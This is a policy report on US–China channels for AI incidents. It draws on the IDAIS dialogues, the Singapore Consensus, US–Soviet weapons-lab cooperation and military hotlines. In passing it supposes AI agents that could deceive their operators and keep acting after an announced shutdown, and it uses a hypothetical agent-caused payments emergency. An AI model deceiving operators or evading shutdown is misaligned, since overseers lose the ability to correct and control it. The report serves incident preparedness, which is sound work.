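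| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | Scientists presented the statement to a group of policymakers |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start | Scientists met senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

A fifth session in 2026 produced the London Declaration, which focuses on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological harm. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the signatories called for better protection of critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards on the most advanced models and better ways to test them.

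The scientists begin each meeting with technical discussion and agree on a statement, then brief officials on it in person. The organisers say the officials in Beijing responded with enthusiasm, but do not report any commitment from them or any arrangement for reaching them afterwards.

Some participants also met officials separately. On 24 July 2025, during the IDAIS meeting, Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received experts including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who was attending IDAIS. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) links the reception to the city's World AI Conference and does not mention IDAIS. According to *Special Edition*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, Hinton also discussed AI safety in private meetings with Chinese officials during that visit. A famous scientist can thus get an appointment with a powerful official,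 but an appointment during a conference is much easier to arrange than a phone call during a crisis.

The group also seems to have better access to Chinese officials than to American ones. The organisers twice describe meetings with senior Chinese officials but mention no comparable briefing for serving American officials, and none of the first four meetings took place in the United States. If an American model caused an emergency in China, the group might find it easier to explain the situation to the Chinese government than to get a response from the US government.

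IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories of the Shanghai statement. Most work at universities and research institutes, but they include Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Another signatory, Wei Kai of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, chairs a working group in the AI Industry Alliance. These three are closer to the companies' engineers than most Brookings–Tsinghua participants are.

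IDAIS participants have also helped to build a Chinese institution. The Carnegie Endowment traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to years of work by influential Chinese figures who also took part in international discussions. Its leaders include Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and all three have signed IDAIS statements. No one has named people who link a dialogue to the Lima statement in this way. The overlap does not prove that IDAIS led to the association, since Carnegie dates Chinese scientists' concern about AI safety to the late 2010s, but it suggests that a dialogue can gain influence when its members take up positions at home.

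The Venice statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces in part, calls for experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Two years later the American and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel. Nobody has publicly traced that channel to the statement, and the designs differ, because the scientists wanted an international body while the governments chose a bilateral line.

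### Joint papers

Consensus papers involve more people than private dialogues can. In April 2025 more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore to agree on research priorities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*. The resulting paper, the Singapore Consensus, covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems already in use.

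After a second meeting in May 2026, the contributors added a heading on society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents under that heading. A companion paper sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that each agent should have a traceable identity and be possible to interrupt. Both would help in the refund emergency. If the agent's identity had been visible in its traffic, officials in B could have known within minutes whom to call.

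The 2026 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as people from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes. None are from CAISI, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Hu Naying of CAICT, who chairs a governance group in the Chinese Alliance, both contributed, so people from both industry bodies have now worked on the same document.

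By working on such a paper, contributors can learn which dangers their counterparts take seriously and how those counterparts use technical terms. They may also notice who answers comments quickly and who has to consult a superior first. For the paper on agents, developers also described their safety practices, so competitors could compare methods without showing each other their systems.

They learn much less about what would matter in an incident. Casper and Mindermann say that safety research is often a shared interest "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". That exception probably covers much of what an engineer would need to know about a rival's unreleased model or how its monitoring system works. Contributors also take part as individuals, so an Alibaba researcher can agree that agents should be interruptible without knowing who at Alibaba could interrupt one at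 midnight, or whether the company would let that person speak to an American.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly review of the evidence, has a more formal connection to governments. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of its advisory panel, while independent experts kept full control of the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Governments therefore know who their representative is, but the panel exists to advise on a publication, and the nominations do not oblige anyone to answer an urgent message.

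### Adding scientists and industry specialists

In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend including more scientists and technical experts, including industry specialists, in track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues. They argue that identifying technical problems and solutions requires people who understand the technology. They also want the national laboratories to organise some of the meetings. Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory whose Cooperative Monitoring Center is among the organisers they propose.

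The first recommendation is convincing, especially for a dialogue made up mostly of security specialists. A parallel dialogue on the digital economy already mixes former officials and academics with people from industry. It held its eighth meeting in Beijing in October 2025, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the members of both delegations. Publishing the names makes it easier for a new official to find out whom to ask, although it may make participants more careful about what they say.

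Inviting more scientists is too broad a goal for emergency planning. A Turing Award winner may understand better than anyone why an agent could deceive its operators but not know how a particular company stores its logs. The dialogues have attracted eminent researchers and company founders, but they would also need a few less famous people who handle incidents at the large developers and know which colleague can shut down a customer's agent.

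The case for the national laboratories is more mixed. Their staff have technical training and established links to government, which professors often lack. But Sandia is operated for the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency, so Chinese participants would be unlikely to regard its staff as independent. Both governments would also lose some of the deniability that Edelman values if laboratory staff attended. Camp and Bachman are also recommending a role for their own employer. A university could host the meeting and a laboratory could send experts, which would keep much of the benefit with fewer political drawbacks.

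### What an acquaintance could do during an emergency

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has survived changes of president, a pandemic and years of worsening relations. Xiao acknowledged at the Brookings webinar that new sanctions made the talks harder, but the teams continued. In peacetime this continuity helps officials who want to restart a conversation. But a group that meets every six months might not meet again until long after an emergency has ended.

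Dialogue members have no duty to answer each other between sessions. A professor may be teaching, asleep or unwilling to get involved. Members also change jobs or lose their access. Meserole's move from Brookings to the Frontier Model Forum brought him closer to the AI companies, but a former official such as Kahl may have fewer people to call in government once another party controls the White House.

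The standing of Chinese participants depends heavily on official approval. Many work for state universities, and Kyle Chan's remark about a green light from the top applies to them too. A Chinese scholar who called an American during a crisis without permission would take a serious personal risk. If the scholar had permission, the American would have to wonder whether the call was a friendly explanation or an official message that Beijing could later disown.

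Deniability is the main reason for this doubt. It helps people try out ideas, because nobody is embarrassed if a suggestion fails. But at hour 6 of the refund emergency, B's leaders need a statement from someone who cannot withdraw it the next morning.

The members may therefore be most useful to their own governments. In the refund emergency, a scientist in B who has discussed what terms like "shut down" mean with people from A could explain to B's leaders why payments kept failing after the company had cut off the agent. She would not need to call anyone abroad, and her own leaders might trust her more than they would trust a foreign engineer. To give this advice in time, she would have to be on her government's list of people to consult.

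An acquaintance abroad could also serve as a backup when no one answers the official line. The message should be short, such as a request that someone in the other government pick up the telephone. A private contact could pass that on without interpreting evidence or making promises. This would still take some preparation, and the participants' published accounts do not describe any.

Participants first need current contact details for one another. An email address from an old conference list could delay a warning, just as an inbox delayed OpenAI's warning to Australia. Each participant would need a mobile number, a second way to be reached and a deputy for holidays. The group could check these details at every meeting and make occasional test calls in between. Because AI can now imitate a familiar voice, the recipient should also be able to confirm the caller's identity, for instance by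 ringing back on a number the two had exchanged in person.

The contact also needs a known route to a decision-maker. The scientist should have the number of a particular duty office, rather than just acquaintances in the ministry, and the office's staff should know her name and have agreed to take her call. Her counterpart abroad does not have to know every official along the route, but does need to know whether it exists. Otherwise he might think he had warned a government when his warning had reached only the scientist.

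Chinese and American experts who might call each other in an emergency need permission to do so. Each government could approve a few names in advance and state what they may pass on, such as the time of a failure, the system affected and a request for an official reply. Employers would have to agree too, particularly companies whose staff might learn of an incident through their work. Written permission would help protect the Chinese expert from accusations of unauthorised contact and the American from suspicion of helping a rival. It would also make the call harder to deny, but that is acceptable once an emergency has begun.

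## US and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories, 1988 to the 1990s

Professors in the US–China dialogues would need their governments' permission to help in an emergency. American and Soviet nuclear weapons scientists had their governments' permission from their first joint work. In 1987, diplomats in Geneva could not agree on how to verify a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests, so both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to help, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, a page on Lab-to-Lab, an archived website about the collaboration. The next year, the scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. In the 1990s, they worked together to protect Russia's bomb material from theft.

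Siegfried Hecker directed the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos during those years. In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a book on the collaboration, Hecker (2023) argues that the scientists had to take part themselves. He writes that heads of state could manage the risk of nuclear war between the two countries, but that after the Soviet Union broke up, the greater risk was theft, which the people who worked with the weapons and materials understood best. Hecker led much of the work and is proud of it, so his account needs checking against others.

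### A dispute over the size of explosions

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It banned underground weapons tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate did not ratify the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

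The accusations arose largely from a poor correction for geology, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union recorded the waves from each explosion, and analysts calculated a magnitude M from their size. They then worked out the yield q, in kilotons, from the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The constants A and B came from earlier explosions of known yield, many of them in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, does, so the same explosion looks bigger at Semipalatinsk. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965. In 1977 an official US panel accepted that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction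 the data suggested, to avoid underestimating a Soviet test.

Officials also misused the random error. The method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less was below one in 40, and a government planning to cheat could not know whether the measurement would be too high or too low. Analysts could also have narrowed the range by combining measurements from different kinds of wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

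Data from a few Soviet tests of known yield would have determined the correction. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only on ratification, and senators were withholding ratification because they distrusted the measurements. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

President Reagan wanted to replace the seismic method with an American one called CORRTEX. Crews drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens, and analysts estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration expected estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Van der Vink and Paine suspected a political motive, because CORRTEX works only at announced tests and so cannot police a complete ban. A Pentagon official who had just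 left office said in 1988 that some colleagues liked this limitation because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban. The scientists were therefore working on a well-defined task that politicians had chosen partly for political reasons.

### Two explosions, measured by both sides

The governments agreed to stage one explosion at each country's test site and let both teams measure it. Nick Aquilina, who managed the Nevada site, describes the preparations in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Nick Aquilina* (2007). In January 1988 a Soviet delegation spent a week in Nevada working out where its people would sleep, eat and keep their equipment. Each country could have at most 45 people at the other's site at once, and sent a list of a few hundred candidates beforehand. The host could strike names from the list but seldom did.

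The US Air Force flew drill rigs, trailers and electronics to Semipalatinsk in six of its largest cargo planes. A photograph on Lab-to-Lab's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows airmen tying down 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment. American drillers worked twelve-hour shifts at Semipalatinsk, and some stayed for 79 days. Every evening the team leaders negotiated the next day's work plan with their Soviet hosts.

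| | Nevada, 17 August 1988 | Semipalatinsk, 14 September 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| American method | CORRTEX | CORRTEX |
| Soviet method | A similar cable system, plus distant seismic stations | A similar cable system |
| Yield made public | 155–163 kilotons by CORRTEX, 140 by Soviet seismic stations | None; Moscow gave Washington the figure, and Washington refused to release it |
| What the host kept secret | The design of the bomb | The design of the bomb |

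The second hole kept the visitors away from the host's bomb and the instruments around it. The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five earlier tests and agreed that they could be published. The US government kept those yields secret too, along with its own values for A and B, so outside scientists could not use them to check the accusations.

The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans because their preferred method put their own test at 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the seismic method they had dismissed put it at 140, as planned. The Soviet news agency TASS gladly reported this. The higher reading does not prove a violation, since it is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140, and the State Department declared that the test had kept to the limit. But it showed that an on-site instrument could also raise a false alarm.

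Viktor Mikhaylov led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy. In his memoir, *Ya Yastreb (I Am a "Hawk")*, Mikhaylov (1993) recalls that the scientists took the results to Geneva, where their debates sometimes lasted far into the night. He writes that technical results may look unambiguous, but some uncertainty always remains. The White House was less cautious, stating on the day of the second test that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

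Negotiators completed new verification rules, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine think well-calibrated seismic stations would have done as well. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and seismic readings from Norway matched the published yields of four of them to within 30 per cent. Four tests are a small sample, but a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached the same conclusion. If they are right, the experiment mattered mainly because officials who distrusted distant readings could accept measurements that their own people had made at the test sites. According to Lab-to-Lab, Mikhaylov thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists".

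### From directors' visits to direct contracts

In December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, Hecker suggested to the US Energy Department that joint research might stop Russian weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. Early in 1992, the directors of the laboratories in the closed cities of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 visited Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and the American directors then visited them. According to Talmadge's *Striking a Balance*, an independent study that draws on interviews with participants from both countries, the directors wanted to work on nuclear security at once, but the department allowed only pure science. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first contract in October 1992, for experiments with very strong magnetic fields.

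Meanwhile, the governments were negotiating over nuclear security themselves, with about $10 million from Congress. A senior American official complained that committees had to prepare every message, which allowed "one significant round every few months". After nearly two years, the governments agreed to improve security on a single production line, which handled uranium unsuitable for bombs.

In April 1994 Charles Curtis, the new undersecretary of energy, told Hecker that the laboratories should go ahead. Their Russian colleagues needed Mikhaylov's consent and got it after a weekend of telephone calls. Augustson and Phillips (1996), who both worked on the programme at Los Alamos, report in *Nuclear Materials Protection, Control, and Accounting in the Russian Federation* that staff there signed six contracts with Arzamas-16 in two days that June. They and their colleagues divided the money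 about equally among Russian salaries, American salaries and equipment.

Five of the contracts covered parts of a system for tracking nuclear material, and the sixth paid for combining them in a model storage site. Palm readers, badges and personal identification numbers controlled the doors. Bar codes tracked each container, and detectors compared its radiation with a stored record to confirm what was inside. The Russians designed and built the model site, and about half of its 39 systems were Russian. It was running by January 1995. Mikhaylov had the scientists set it up again next to his office in Moscow, where well over 100 officials and facility staff saw it in one day.

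The laboratories also protected nuclear material. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, only a decrepit fence and an unarmed watchman had guarded a building full of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. Scientists from both countries had largely finished a new security system there by the end of 1994. Funding for the laboratory programme grew from $2 million in 1994 to $15 million in 1995 and a planned $45 million in 1996.

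| | Laboratory to laboratory | Government to government |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear security agreement | June 1994, two months after Curtis's approval | September 1993, after nearly two years |
| Russian sites where work had begun | 9 by the end of 1996 | 17 by 1997 |
| Sites Talmadge rates as highly significant | 5 | 1 |
| Sites she rates as of low significance | None | 9 |

The laboratories did well even though they began with some of the most secret sites. The comparison with the governments favours them a little, because the laboratories concentrated on defence sites and the governments on civilian ones, so the laboratories were bound to reach more of the important material. Still, Russian negotiators had repeatedly refused to discuss weapons-usable material in the government talks.

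Russian law kept Americans out of the most sensitive buildings, so the scientists devised a substitute for visits. Russian staff would certify in writing what they had installed and supply technical reports, photographs and videotapes of the equipment in use. The laboratories agreed on these "assurances" in autumn 1995 and then applied them at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. A government evaluator who vouched for an extract from an AI agent's log would be using the same idea.

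### How central control slowed the work

The first setback came in 1995, when senior officials decided to prepare a report on nuclear security for Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. The US State and Defense Departments insisted on including a tentative plan for the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads. Russian scientists had not yet persuaded their government to accept the plan, and it promptly refused. The scientists did not win the government over until the winter of 1997–98, and the report never appeared. The American and Chinese governments could make the same mistake if they announced the details of the incident channel before the technical staff had won support at home.

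In 1997 Energy Department officials merged the two programmes and took over the negotiations. The next year they issued standard rules without consulting the Russians and applied them to projects already under way, freezing or cancelling some. Hecker told Talmadge that in two years the laboratories had gone from being "the brains of the program to being the hands of the program". Control tightened in Russia too. Mikhaylov resigned in 1998, the security service (FSB) gained influence, and American scientists who had visited many times now waited six weeks for a visa. In 1999 the Energy Department demanded physical access that Russian law forbade, although it had accepted the assurances in writing. When Russia refused, the department stopped signing new contracts for the six most sensitive sites, but the overall budget for nuclear security kept growing, to more than $170 million in 2001.

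The officials had reasonable complaints. Scientists had chosen projects building by building, sometimes picking those that would create goodwill over those that would secure material soonest, and some had promoted their own laboratory's products. Congress held the department responsible for the money. The US Department of Commerce later alleged that, as part of this programme, Los Alamos had shipped goods to Russia without export licences four times between 1994 and 1996, and that Livermore had done so once. Even state laboratories with official backing could be accused of breaking the export rules that worry company engineers today.

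Talmadge concludes that officials should set goals, find money and provide the legal framework, while scientists negotiate and run the projects. She points out that a separate programme for naval reactor fuel, which the laboratories still ran, remained highly effective in the same years, even as relations between Washington and Moscow worsened. This is good evidence that worsening relations do not explain the slowdown, but it is not conclusive, because the Russian navy was a different partner with its own interests.

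### Why these participants worked well together

Nearly everyone had a counterpart with a similar job. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, had been deputy director of Los Alamos. Aquilina dealt with General Il'enko, who ran the Semipalatinsk site, and engineers dealt with engineers. The specialists also corrected the diplomats' technical mistakes. One draft in Geneva called for a single unbroken core of rock from a hole two or three thousand feet deep, but any driller knew the core would break. Diplomats drafting rules for AI incidents could make a similar mistake by requiring a developer to switch off every copy of an open-weight model, which no developer can do.

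The scientists could not commit their states, but they knew how to get a decision. They settled the details among themselves, and then each group persuaded its own superiors. Hecker described this as "you work your government, we'll work our government". Russian scientists included FSB officers in early, informal planning, which made the FSB less likely to block a project later. Chinese and American engineers who want to exchange incident data could involve their own security agencies just as early.

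Trust depended on repeated dealings between the same people. An American who watched the director of Arzamas-16 sign the first security contracts remembered him pausing, apparently to weigh the personal risk. By then, scientists from his laboratory and its American partner had been visiting each other for more than two years and had completed experiments together. After 1997 many American scientists left the programme, and each departure set the work back by months or even years. A government that changed its AI delegates at every meeting would face the same setbacks.

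None of this meant the scientists could reach each other in a political crisis. From February 2014, when the crisis over Ukraine began, both governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences, according to Hecker. Russia had already said in 2013 that it considered the joint work at its sites essentially complete, and it formally ended the nuclear material programme in December 2014, according to Lab-to-Lab's *Nuclear Materials*. The friendships lasted longer. Both governments ignored the thirtieth anniversary of the joint tests in 2018, but scientists in the former Chelyabinsk-70 wrote to Hecker to celebrate it, according to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. Governments setting up an AI incident line could agree in advance that duty officers and their technical deputies may keep talking even if all visits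 stop.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The weapons laboratories belonged to their states. Contractors ran the American ones, but the government paid for nearly all their work. Once Curtis and Mikhaylov had agreed, the scientists could sign contracts, travel and open some of their buildings. Unlike OpenAI and DeepSeek, the laboratories had no customers to lose by admitting a weakness. Engineers at these companies also work for managers who may prefer to say nothing. Today's government evaluators have a status similar to that of the weapons scientists, but the companies hold the logs.

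Washington and Beijing could partly make up for this with contracts. In January 1994 Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed an umbrella agreement that let them add projects without renegotiating terms each time. Each government could sign a similar standing agreement with its own large developers, paying for engineers' time on drills and settling in advance which facts they may share. The 1990s programme paid participants on both sides, which is one reason they had time for it.

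Technical equality is also harder to arrange in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States conducted about 220 underground nuclear tests and the Soviet Union about 278, so neither had much to learn from the other about the basics. In AI, American officials believe their companies are ahead and worry that any technical exchange will help China catch up. This is a reason to choose a task on which the two sides are nearly equal, such as recording network traffic.

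The nuclear and AI cases differ most in what the participants would measure. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about yield for more than a decade, even though it is a single physical quantity with an agreed unit. A model's safety has no such unit, and even evaluators from friendly countries disagreed about whether the same agent had behaved acceptably. A joint experiment to decide whether a model is safe would probably lead to a longer dispute than the one over yield in Geneva.

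Some facts about an AI incident can be measured, much like the yield of a nuclear test. Engineers can count an agent's requests to a server, list the addresses they came from and record when the last one arrived. The two countries could therefore stage a harmless incident. A company in one would run an older open-weight agent against a test server in the other, then announce that it had shut the agent down. Each side would record the traffic with its own tools, and they would compare times. If requests kept arriving after the announced shutdown, the engineers would have found the problem of leftover scripts in a rehearsal instead of a real crisis. The other country's instruments would record only the traffic that reached its own server, much as the CORRTEX cable measured a nuclear test from a separate hole, so the company would not have to show anyone the inside of its systems.

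## US–China military hotlines and the maritime safety working group

China has often cut off military contacts with the United States when relations became tense, just as Washington and Moscow stopped letting their nuclear weapons scientists meet after 2014. China and the United States have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Their naval and air officers also have a forum on safety at sea that is supposed to meet every year. These channels are close precedents for the AI incident channel because they connect the same two governments, but in most of the crises on public record, the Chinese side did not take the American call.

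### The leaders' line and the defence telephone link

In April 1998, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Chinese Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure telephone link between the two countries' presidents. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the negotiations to the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. The presidents have all the authority a crisis could require, but they seldom talk to a rival without preparation.

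In the early 2000s, American officials proposed a separate hotline between the two countries' armed forces. The talks dragged on until President George W. Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao in September 2007 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). David Sedney of the Pentagon and Major General Qian Lihua of the Chinese defence ministry signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008 (Defense News, *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line*, 2009). Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart, General Liang Guanglie, on a recent promotion (*Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008). The two sides added video in 2015.

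The two sides arrange calls on this link in writing. The USC U.S.-China Institute has published the annex that sets the voluntary procedure for crisis calls. In ordinary times, the side that wants to talk sends a written proposal 48 hours ahead, naming the caller, the person wanted, the reason and two possible times. In a crisis, the caller can skip the notice period, but the other side still has 24 hours to reply in writing and may decline. The two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal. If the person wanted is unavailable, either side may suggest someone else, including someone more junior.

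In the hypothetical refund emergency, an office that followed these rules could send its first reply at hour 24, when most payments were working again. The rules suit two ministers who need interpreters and briefing papers, but an AI incident line would have to be much faster.

### The maritime agreement

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement is three months older than the presidents' link and works quite differently. The U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense (1998), in *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, provided for three kinds of meeting:

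- **Annual meetings** last two or three days, and the countries take turns as host. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes officers who work at sea and civilians from the defence and foreign ministries.
- **Working groups** of specialists study subjects that the annual meeting has chosen, then report back to it.
- **Special meetings** deal with a particular concern, if both sides agree to hold one.

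The delegation leaders sign a summary in English and Chinese. They may release the summary, but the rest of the discussion stays confidential. A side that cannot attend must say so in writing. Either side can end the agreement with three months' notice.

The participants know the subject well. In November 2017, for example, staff from the US Pacific Command, Pacific Fleet and Pacific Air Forces met Chinese naval and air force officers in Honolulu, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *USPACOM Representatives Work with Chinese Counterparts at Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2017). Rear Admiral Wang Dazhong, deputy chief of staff of the Chinese navy, led the Chinese delegation. Officers at this level can explain why a pilot flew too close and can get an instruction changed at home.

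However, the agreement does not set up a phone line between the two sides. Hudson Institute's *A military hotline would mean little* points out that it also lacks procedures for unexpected encounters, unlike a similar agreement between Washington and Moscow. The two defence ministries partly filled that gap in 2014 with a non-binding memorandum on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and the two sides now review their compliance at the maritime meetings.

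The meetings have not always been annual. The third took place in April 2002, more than four years after the signing (Office of International Information Programs, 2002). A proposed US–China working group on AI is modeled on this agreement, so the agreement's weaknesses are relevant to AI contacts too.

### Which calls got through

The table lists the best-known attempts to communicate during a crisis. No public account attributes any of the failures to equipment. Beijing seldom explains why it does not respond, so the causes given are the most likely ones.

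| Event | Attempt | Delay or outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days | Political choice |
| Collision of a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | The US ambassador called the Foreign Ministry | 12 hours without an answer | Probably missing authority |
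| Chinese seizure of a US underwater drone, 2016 | The Americans radioed the Chinese ship | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them | Missing authority or political choice |
| Chinese fear of a US attack, October 2020 | General Mark Milley called his counterpart | The call went through | None; both sides wanted to talk |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach their counterparts | No contact | Political choice |
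| US shooting down of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Austin requested a call on the defence link | Refused | Political choice |

The 2001 collision happened before the defence link existed. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was an admiral and could discuss the accident as well as anyone in the embassy. His expertise did not help, because for 12 hours no Chinese official would speak to him. The Foreign Ministry eventually answered, which suggests that officials had been waiting for instructions, but the silence could also have been deliberate.

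The 2020 reassurance is the clearest success. American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack shortly before the US presidential election. Freeman and McFarland write that unofficial (track 2) contacts helped bring that fear to the Pentagon's attention. Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then called his Chinese counterpart and told him there would be no surprise. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) gives his reported words as "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Milley could not guarantee this, because the chairman advises the president and does not command forces, but he was senior enough for the Chinese to take him seriously.

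China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The annex on crisis calls assigns the yearly review of proposed calls to a meeting held under the defence policy talks, so China had also closed the forum in which the two sides were supposed to discuss why calls failed.

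China's refusal to use the link in February 2023 did not necessarily break any rule. If the Chinese defence ministry sent its refusal in writing within 24 hours, it followed the procedure in the annex. American officials thought the link existed because both sides were concerned about exactly this kind of event. The ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

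A video call in December 2023 ended a freeze of about 16 months in U.S.–China military communication. It followed a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco. A Chinese spokesperson said the call had "yielded positive and constructive outcomes", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. The maritime working group met in Honolulu in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024).

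The maritime specialists kept meeting after a quarrel between ministers in 2024, unlike in 2022. The maritime delegations held their annual meeting in Shandong from 6 to 8 November 2024. Less than two weeks later, China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). The maritime officers still held their next annual meeting on schedule, in Hawaii in November 2025 (CGTN, *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2025).

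### Military talks in 2026

The two militaries talked regularly in 2026. The maritime working group met in Hawaii in May and again alongside the annual meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reported that the delegations reviewed a year of encounters and discussed subjects for 2027.

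A second body, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, deals with crises directly. It dates from 2020 and is meant to meet annually, but its meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 was only the fourth. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the bureau that handles the Americas in the Chinese military's international office. They discussed further channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Both are policy officials whose job is the relationship between the two sides, so they are well placed to write a procedure, but someone else would have to staff a hotline at night.

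At the September summit that produced the AI incident channel, the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible", Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the new emphasis on working-level contacts was an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two sides were still negotiating the memorandum in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the US administration had slowed the talks, so Beijing is not the only source of delay.

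This is a good year for US–China military contacts by the standards of the past decade, and both leaders want that to continue. On 13 November the Chinese defence ministry said that it valued "strategic communication with the U.S. military", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The meetings do not show that anyone would answer the phone after another collision, because the channels were also active before several earlier breakdowns.

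### Why Beijing often does not answer

One explanation is that China treats communication as a favour, suspending contact to show anger and offering to restore it when it wants better relations. The timing of past arrangements fits this explanation. The 2008 agreement followed a year that included a Chinese anti-satellite test and a dispute over US warships seeking shelter in Hong Kong. Two military memoranda followed the American indictment of Chinese hackers in 2014, and the crisis working group followed the quarrels of 2020. If China negotiates mainly to repair relations, it has little reason to use the resulting hotline while relations are breaking down.

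The need for permission adds to the delay. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese system that is built to pass information down more than up. An officer who spoke to Americans without permission could face accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has consulted the relevant bodies and settled on a response. That can take days. Some Chinese strategists also describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and an early reassuring call would give up that chance.

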